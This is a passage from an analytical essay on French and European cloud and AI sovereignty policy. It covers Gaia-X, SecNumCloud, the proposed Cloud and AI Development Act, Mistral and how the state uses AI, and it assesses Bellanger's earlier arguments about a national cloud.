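Gaia-X is an association that writes common rules so that many providers can work together as a federation. It runs no data centres. Providers describe their services in a standard machine-readable format, including where they keep data and which law applies, and accredited bodies check the descriptions. Customers can then compare services, combine them and move between them. The strictest label requires European control, but a service can take part without that label.

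The Gaia-X association also admitted Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei. It reserved board seats for companies with headquarters in Europe, but the new members could join the working groups that drafted the rules. Supporters argued that standards without the market leaders would be useless. Scaleway concluded that the leaders were benefiting most, and left in November 2021. By 2025 Gaia-X was working mainly as a standards body, and its rules were the basis for shared data systems in industries such as car manufacturing.

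Gaia-X has something in common with the agreements Bellanger proposed between national data agencies. But he wanted states to impose the rules by law, whereas Gaia-X relies on companies choosing to follow its rules.

### SecNumCloud and the "cloud de confiance"

After Cloudwatt, France turned from owning clouds to certifying them. Breton had argued for a similar approach in 2019, when he told senators that shareholding and sovereignty were fundamentally different and that the state could protect itself through clear, lasting rules. He had also led the government's industrial plan for cloud computing, jointly with OVH, from 2013. The plan called for a security label, which the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, developed into SecNumCloud.

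SecNumCloud began as a demanding test of technical security. The March 2022 version added protection against foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU and keep customers' data there. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the provider's capital, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%.

The French government announced its "cloud de confiance" (trusted cloud) policy on 17 May 2021. In a written question to the minister, *Stratégie de défense de l'écosystème Cloud*, Latombe credited the policy with keeping public data away from companies not under the exclusive control of the relevant courts. The government's *Stratégie nationale pour le cloud* followed in November 2021, with €1.9 billion of public and private money.

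As a compromise, the policy let French companies run American software under licence and still qualify. Orange and Capgemini formed Bleu to sell Microsoft's services, and Thales formed S3NS with Google. In a written question in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy objected that such services looked French but depended on American technology, and that certifying them would hold back a truly sovereign cloud. ANSSI qualified S3NS in December 2025.

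Jean-Paul Smets, founder of the free-software company Nexedi, attacks the whole approach in *Confiance numérique ou autonomie, il faut choisir* (2023). He argues that ANSSI's role and the growth of European rules make the market hostile to companies like his. He thinks this speeds up the adoption of American cloud technology and raises the risk of a general breakdown, because the favoured services are centralised. Smets has a commercial interest in this argument, but the arrival of Bleu and S3NS supports his point about American technology. However, an operator under French control does reduce the reach of American courts, even if its software is American.

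### From French certificate to European law

France tried to include its protection against foreign law in a common European certificate. According to EUISS (2025), the EU's security policy institute, a technical effort to harmonise standards became a political dispute among member states, chiefly over how to treat American providers. Drafters dropped the sovereignty requirements in 2024. The Cour des comptes says France has until now been "relatively isolated" on these questions.

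The Commission returned to the subject on 3 June 2026 with the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation. Member states would have to assess the sovereignty risks of the cloud services they buy for critical public functions. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out its four levels of assurance:

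- Level 1: the infrastructure is in the EU.
- Level 2: the provider demonstrates its independence from countries outside the Union.
- Level 3: ownership, control and staff meet EU criteria.
- Level 4: the whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from outside.

Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that the Act does not exclude foreign providers outright. Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, found that the text never defines sovereignty, its central term. Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and the legal scholar Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the Act to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats a political dependence as an information security issue. In mid-November 2026, the proposal was still before the European Parliament and the member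 states. According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026), members of the Parliament wanted the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry grow.

Bellanger has no known link to the Act. Only its fourth level deals with the foreign equipment he complained about, so the lower levels would not satisfy him.

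### Was Bellanger right about the national cloud?

Bellanger told the senators that the national cloud was an incantation because it ran on foreign-brand servers, which he said were subject to the Patriot Act and the Cloud Act, and because nothing protected the data or gave it legal status.

He was wrong about the law on the first point. The Cloud Act applies to service providers that possess or control data, and a manufacturer does not gain control of a customer's files by selling a server. An American server in a French-owned data centre raises other problems, such as hidden weaknesses, withheld updates and export bans.

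His remark has nonetheless held up as a description of dependence. The Cour des comptes found that Europe has very few hardware makers and that chips, network equipment, computers and phones come from the United States and Asia. The auditors settled for careful checking of what the state buys. Software inside the state's own clouds is often foreign as well. An education ministry official told the Assemblée nationale's 2026 inquiry that the ministry planned to stop using VMware, the American product beneath its internal cloud, but that this would be quite complicated. New projects were supposed to avoid such dependence, yet they ran on a version of Linux from Red Hat, which IBM owns.

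Bellanger's second reason is more interesting because French policy moved in his direction for two years. The "Cloud au centre" circular of July 2021 told ministries to prefer the cloud for new projects and to use sovereign infrastructure for particularly sensitive data, including the personal data of French citizens. In May 2023 the government narrowed the rule, and a law of 21 May 2024 confirmed the change. Data now qualify only if a legally protected secret covers them and a breach would be likely to harm public order, public security, health and life, or intellectual property. The Cour des comptes attributes the retreat partly to EU single market rules, which do not let France exclude companies from public contracts so broadly. Neither version made the data a common good, and the current one protects them according to the harm a leak would cause.

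The auditors found that few services had SecNumCloud qualification and that the circular had a real but small effect. The state had invested little in its two shared clouds, Nubo at the tax administration and Pi at the interior ministry, and other ministries used them far too little. Bellanger predicted a weak outcome, but low investment and reluctant users explain most of it, and a legal status for data would not have fixed either problem.

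The Assemblée nationale's 2026 inquiry also complicates Bellanger's account of general foreign control. Its report found that ministries largely preferred to host their systems in-house, and that departments with core state functions firmly controlled theirs. But Bellanger's main concern was the population's data, most of which is held by private companies that these rules do not cover.

Bellanger named one public model he admired, the gendarmerie, which had begun building its own tools from free software in the 2000s, well before his book. The deputy Aurélien Taché praised the gendarmerie's independent digital culture when he opened a hearing in May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 39* (2026).

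### The case against sovereign clouds

Critics' first objection to sovereign clouds is performance. The hyperscalers have spent enormous sums on robust and secure infrastructure, as the Cour des comptes acknowledges, and smaller European companies cannot match their range of services. The education ministry put performance ahead of sovereignty when it chose a host for its staff data. The Cour considered the cost of sovereignty to the state moderate so far, but saw a growing tension between sovereignty and efficiency. Moving an existing system to a sovereign host also takes time and money.

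The national health data platform is a counterexample to the performance argument. It chose Microsoft for the company's technical reputation, and years of legal disputes over the hosting followed. The auditors concluded that the choice had slowed the platform down.

Critics also call such rules protectionist. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, several companies and associations, most of them non-European, consider the Cloud and AI Development Act discriminatory. Some of the strongest advocates of European rules, including Breton at Atos and the heads of OVH, stood to win contracts as a result of those rules. Protection leaves buyers with higher prices or poorer services, and a public body that pays more for hosting has less to spend on everything else.

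It is also unclear whether the effort can still change the market. American companies hold about two thirds of the European cloud, according to SKEMA Publika's *Souveraineté technologique et cyber* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) reports that the Commission found European providers' share has fallen from about 29% in 2017. A witness at the Assemblée nationale's inquiry attributed the view that Europe had lost the battle for the cloud to Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and called it a dangerous illusion. Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness nevertheless recommended the law that became the Cloud and AI Development Act.

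A government can accept most of these objections and still pay for protected hosting for a small set of secrets, where a leak or a sudden cut-off would do far more harm than a slower service. French law now takes roughly this approach. The objections are stronger against Bellanger's proposal, since he wanted everyone's data on French servers.

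## Sovereignty arguments in AI policy

Bellanger prefers the term *intelligence assistée* (assisted intelligence) to artificial intelligence. In 2019 he argued that learning systems draw their power from data, and warned that without digital sovereignty AI would be the most radical means of subjection. He judged France's existing national AI plan, worth €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022, a first step. He wanted military and intelligence funding to lead, an approach he called "civilitaire", from the French words for civil and military.

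Bellanger also made the data argument to the Senate that year. According to Longuet, he asked the senators to imagine a car race in which each engine's power is proportional to the size of its fuel tank, with data as the fuel. In his article for the security journal, he applied the argument to the military, writing that the army of the future would be a learning machine that compares its results with reality and keeps correcting its own software. Civilians and soldiers would have to exchange data, which he called the blood they share.

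The race is a poor model of how AI improves. In 2022, DeepMind researchers measured how training data affects language models, the systems behind chatbots. Doubling the data cut the part of the error that comes from limited data by only about 18%, and for a model of a given size it also doubled the computing needed for training. Bellanger's own figures also imply a smaller role for data. He told the senators that machines improve a millionfold every 20 years and that software progresses 43 times faster, for a combined gain of 43 trillion. The 43 probably comes from a comparison on one type of planning problem, where algorithms became 43,000 times faster over 15 years while processors became 1,000 times faster. That is not a general rate of progress, but if software matters anywhere near that much, a country with plenty of data can still fall behind in AI.

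Bellanger's last known remarks on AI date from March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. *« Génération nu »* (Bellanger, 2022), an essay in the voice of young people whose elders tell them to learn to code, mentions "automates décisionnels" (decision-making machines) alongside the break-up of private life and an "illusory" digital sovereignty. Any application of his ideas to today's chatbots therefore extends what he wrote.

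### The chain of dependence

An AI service needs specialised chips, data centres, training data, a trained model and an application that people use. A foreign company or government can interrupt the service at any of these points, and different laws apply to each.

| Link | Main dependence | Law that matters most | What Bellanger proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designs, made largely in Taiwan | US export controls | Nothing specific |
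| Computing capacity | American cloud companies | The Cloud Act, if the provider is American | Servers on national or European soil |
| Data | Platforms that hold users' data; text from the web | GDPR and copyright law | A sovereign common good, with national encryption |
| Models | American and Chinese developers | The EU's AI Act and the developer's licence | Algorithms on national or European soil, within reach of French judges |
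| Applications | Chatbots, phone systems and app stores | Terms of use and EU competition rules | Platforms under national law |

Bellanger's argument is strongest on data, but it covers only some of the data that AI uses. Language models learn mostly from web pages, books and computer code, and a new legal status for address books and health records would not affect most of that. The new status would matter more for companies that train models on what their users post. In *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique*, her report for the Assemblée nationale's 2026 inquiry, Chatelain (2026) accuses the large platforms of doing this on a massive scale. She also objects to the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, as a blank cheque for using personal data in AI.

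Bellanger asked the senators why an investigating judge should be unable to examine an algorithm because it was abroad, and said people who write racist algorithms should answer to French courts. Moving a modern AI model to France would help less than he assumed, because the model consists of billions of numbers. A judge could test how it behaves but could not read its rules as one reads a program.

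Chips are the largest gap. His article lists processors among the things under foreign control, but none of his seven emergency measures would produce one. Dependence on foreign chips is a risk even between allies. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most EU countries, though not to France, and withdrew it in May.

Bellanger's idea of the *résogiciel*, an integrated system run by one operator, fits AI better than his argument about data does. A company that owns the cloud, the model and the assistant on a user's phone has built something very like it. Laure de La Raudière, head of the French telecoms regulator, called generative AI "a new intermediary between the internet and users" in a Politico interview republished by Arcep (2026). In Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* (2026), two researchers at the AI Now Institute,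 an American research group, make a related criticism of the EU for treating cloud and AI as separate markets, arguing that it cannot have sovereignty over AI without sovereignty over the cloud. Lemoine's *Quelle souveraineté numérique ?* had already described cloud, big data and AI as interlocking in early 2023.

### From the Villani report to the Paris summit

The €1.5 billion plan followed *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, a report that the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani gave the government in March 2018. Villani wanted France and Europe to stay independent of the American and Chinese leaders in AI, and proposed concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence. He also proposed "data commons", arrangements for companies and public bodies to pool data for particular uses. Despite the similar name, these differed from Bellanger's common good, which would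 limit individual control. Villani wanted to strengthen each person's right to move their own data.

The plan gave the leading role to research, whereas Bellanger had wanted the armed forces and intelligence services to lead. Inria, the national computer science institute, coordinated the research programme. According to a 2021 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, Inria's contract with the state for 2019 to 2023 presents it as the state's "bras armé" (armed wing) for building digital sovereignty through research. The plan also paid for Jean Zay, a public supercomputer that began operating in 2019. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with processors from Nvidia, which is also American.

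ChatGPT then drew attention to sovereignty in AI, as Snowden's revelations had for data. In April 2023 the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, spoke at a business debate on national sovereignty policy. The consultancy Wavestone (2023) began its account of the debate by saying that ChatGPT's success had revived the argument over Europe's place in AI. Politicians had an obvious reason to worry about foreign models, whether or not they had read Bellanger.

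The government made the sovereignty claim most openly around the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The industry ministry told deputies that France's independence and sovereignty were at stake, in a reply that the Assemblée nationale published on 12 February. Macron announced €109 billion of investment, nearly all of it private. Much of the money was foreign. The United Arab Emirates promised €30 to €50 billion for a data centre campus, and the Canadian fund Brookfield promised €20 billion. The servers would be in France, though, as Bellanger wanted.

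About sixty states signed a declaration at the summit that also covered linguistic diversity and intellectual property. In a speech, the Ministère de la Culture concluded that there can be no technological sovereignty without cultural sovereignty. France had already proposed Alt-Edic, a European consortium for language technologies, to the Commission in December 2023, and in March 2025 the ministry linked this work to the challenge to Europe's sovereignty. Alt-Edic pools language data, which Bellanger's scheme barely covers, so that models work well in European languages.

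The experts who opened the deputies' debate on AI strategy on 4 March 2025 were Bernard Benhamou, who had written on digital sovereignty since 2006, and Jean-Marie Cavada, a former member of the European Parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2025). By then Benhamou ran an institute named after the subject and was a more obvious person to invite than Bellanger.

### European plans, Mistral and the measures of 2026

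The Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025 concentrates on computing capacity, which it presents as a condition of technological sovereignty. It supports at least 13 "AI factories", public supercomputers open to companies and researchers, and sets aside €20 billion of public and private investment for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe does not make these chips, so the plan relies on a larger supply from abroad. The Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026, which the plan announced, adds rules on which cloud services governments may buy.

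Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the French government's main hope for AI models. The public investment bank Bpifrance is a shareholder, and ministries buy Mistral's models. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in September 2025, valuing Mistral at €11.7 billion. The deal gave Mistral a large European shareholder, although a director of the state-owned Caisse des dépôts told the 2026 inquiry that companies needing more than €100 million cannot raise it on European markets. Dataiku, an AI company founded in Paris in 2013, has moved its headquarters to New York.

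In June 2026 the French government announced a further €655 million for AI, about a sixth of the average amount planned for each European gigafactory. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called the sum derisory compared with the hundreds of billions that American companies were spending. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) judged the national strategy as a whole more favourably, and recommended consolidating its successes and widening its scope.

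None of these policies has a known link to Bellanger, and those that resemble his ideas have other likely origins. He had told the senators that every party was taking up the word sovereignty, and in AI the parties use it to support opposite policies. Horizons (2025), the centre-right party of former prime minister Édouard Philippe, calls recovering sovereignty "existential" for Europe and says excessive regulation holds back innovation. Debout la France (2025), a nationalist party, accuses the European Commission of selling the French people's data and handing their digital needs to American companies. Debout la France's position is closer to that of Bellanger, who also started from the nation and from data, but he wanted agreements with European partners and never accused the Commission of selling data.

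### New dependence inside the state

Chatelain, a Green deputy, asked ministries and public bodies which AI systems they used. Those with core state functions mostly built their own tools on open models or Mistral's, with French hosting. She found Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude in use elsewhere. The social affairs ministries had Copilot through their existing Microsoft contract, which shows how relying on a supplier for other software can lead to relying on it for AI. France Travail, the employment agency, had a contract with Mistral but also used tools that ran on three American models.

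The ecology ministry spent nearly €1 million on a portal that offers several models, depending on the task and the sensitivity of the data. It advises staff to use Mistral on a SecNumCloud-certified host for anything sensitive, and Mistral accounts for more than 90% of its licence spending. The tax administration runs free language models on its own chips in its own data centres. Its head of information systems, Tomasz Blanc, said that sovereignty ruled out a tool like ChatGPT. He was willing to add Mistral's proprietary models only if he could return to free ones if the company's prices or the risks changed.

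The gendarmerie and police are preparing to move to an AI platform built by the armed forces ministry, and Blanc planned to study it for the tax administration. This only resembles Bellanger's "civilitaire" approach. The reason for sharing the platform is practical, since the ministry has a secure system that others can reuse.

Purchasing rules do not control which AI tools staff use on their own. In a government survey of 1,867 public employees between January and April 2026, 89% already used AI at work, and 55% admitted to using chatbots informally. Chatelain expects this to continue as long as staff think the state's tools are worse than the free American ones, and sees a risk that sensitive data will leak and be used to train foreign models. The minister for public accounts, David Amiel, said the state had to think in weeks or even days. Bellanger's answer would be to make the data subject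 to French law wherever they go, though this would not recover files that employees have already pasted into a chatbot.

Chatelain found that most of the data centres planned in France would benefit the large American cloud companies. Operators have reserved electrical capacity equal to 24% of the installed power of France's nuclear plants. If she is right, the summit's investments may leave France with the servers and less spare electricity, while foreign companies still control the computing.

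CIANum, the government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, said relatively little about AI in *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), where the introduction lists it as one of several unknowns that policy will have to cope with. The council put France's dependence on foreign suppliers at 80 to 90% for software and cloud services, a market of €50 to €70 billion a year. It called absolute sovereignty an illusion and recommended a public fund for digital commons, meaning software and other resources that a community maintains together. These commons are open tools that anyone may use, and they share little with Bellanger's beyond the name.

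In late 2026, European models still trail American and Chinese ones, though Mistral's are good enough for much of the French administration's work.

### National firms, foreign chips and open models

Critics suspect that appeals to sovereignty often serve to protect national firms. The *Manifeste pour la souveraineté technologique et l'autonomie stratégique du numérique* (2025), from the trade association Hub France IA, bears the slogan "Faire réussir l'Europe et ses champions" (making Europe and its champions succeed), which treats the two as one cause. During the AI Act negotiations in 2023, France resisted binding rules for general-purpose AI models. Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, publicly argued that strict rules would harm European companies. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with the American company Microsoft.

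Defenders reply that public buyers can help a supplier without guaranteeing its income. Henri Verdier, a former head of the state's digital service, told the 2026 inquiry that the state should help French companies win international competition rather than shelter them from it. He cited Tchap, the state's own messaging service, which costs 11 cents a year per public employee, compared with €20 for the best private offer. He admitted that the comparison was unfair because the offer was about ten years old, and said the real difference at the time was roughly tenfold. Chatelain agreed that a subsidy should not amount to a promise of public contracts. The same test would apply to Mistral, and the tax administration's conditions illustrate it well.

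Another objection is that European models still run on American chips. In June 2025, Mistral announced a data centre equipped with Nvidia processors at a Paris trade fair where Macron shared a stage with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. The usual reply is that owning a chip leaves a country less exposed than renting a service. An American company can cut off an online model in minutes, whereas an export ban stops new deliveries but leaves existing machines running. That gives the country a few years, which helps in a crisis but does not make it independent. Europe also has some leverage, because the most advanced chip factories need ASML's machines.

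Puel (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, concludes that Europe should look for a course between total technological sovereignty, which he considers an illusion, and brutal vassalage. The Dutch government took a similar approach when it vetoed an American group's takeover of the hosting company Solvinity. After that veto, according to Atlantico's *Et si nous avions tout faux en nous focalisant sur notre souveraineté* (2026), the question was how to keep dependencies from becoming strategic vulnerabilities. A selective policy costs less, but someone has to choose which links in the chain to protect, and every company has a reason to call its own link strategic.

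Open models may offer more independence than a national supplier. A ministry that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever happens to the developer, and can move it to another host. The main weakness of open models is that developers often keep the training data secret and may stop publishing new versions. Chatelain also warns of "open-washing", where a company calls a model open without giving users what they would need to study and rebuild it. Bellanger could easily accept the argument for open models, since he called free software the key to sovereignty. The argument is a stronger objection to a policy that relies on one French company.
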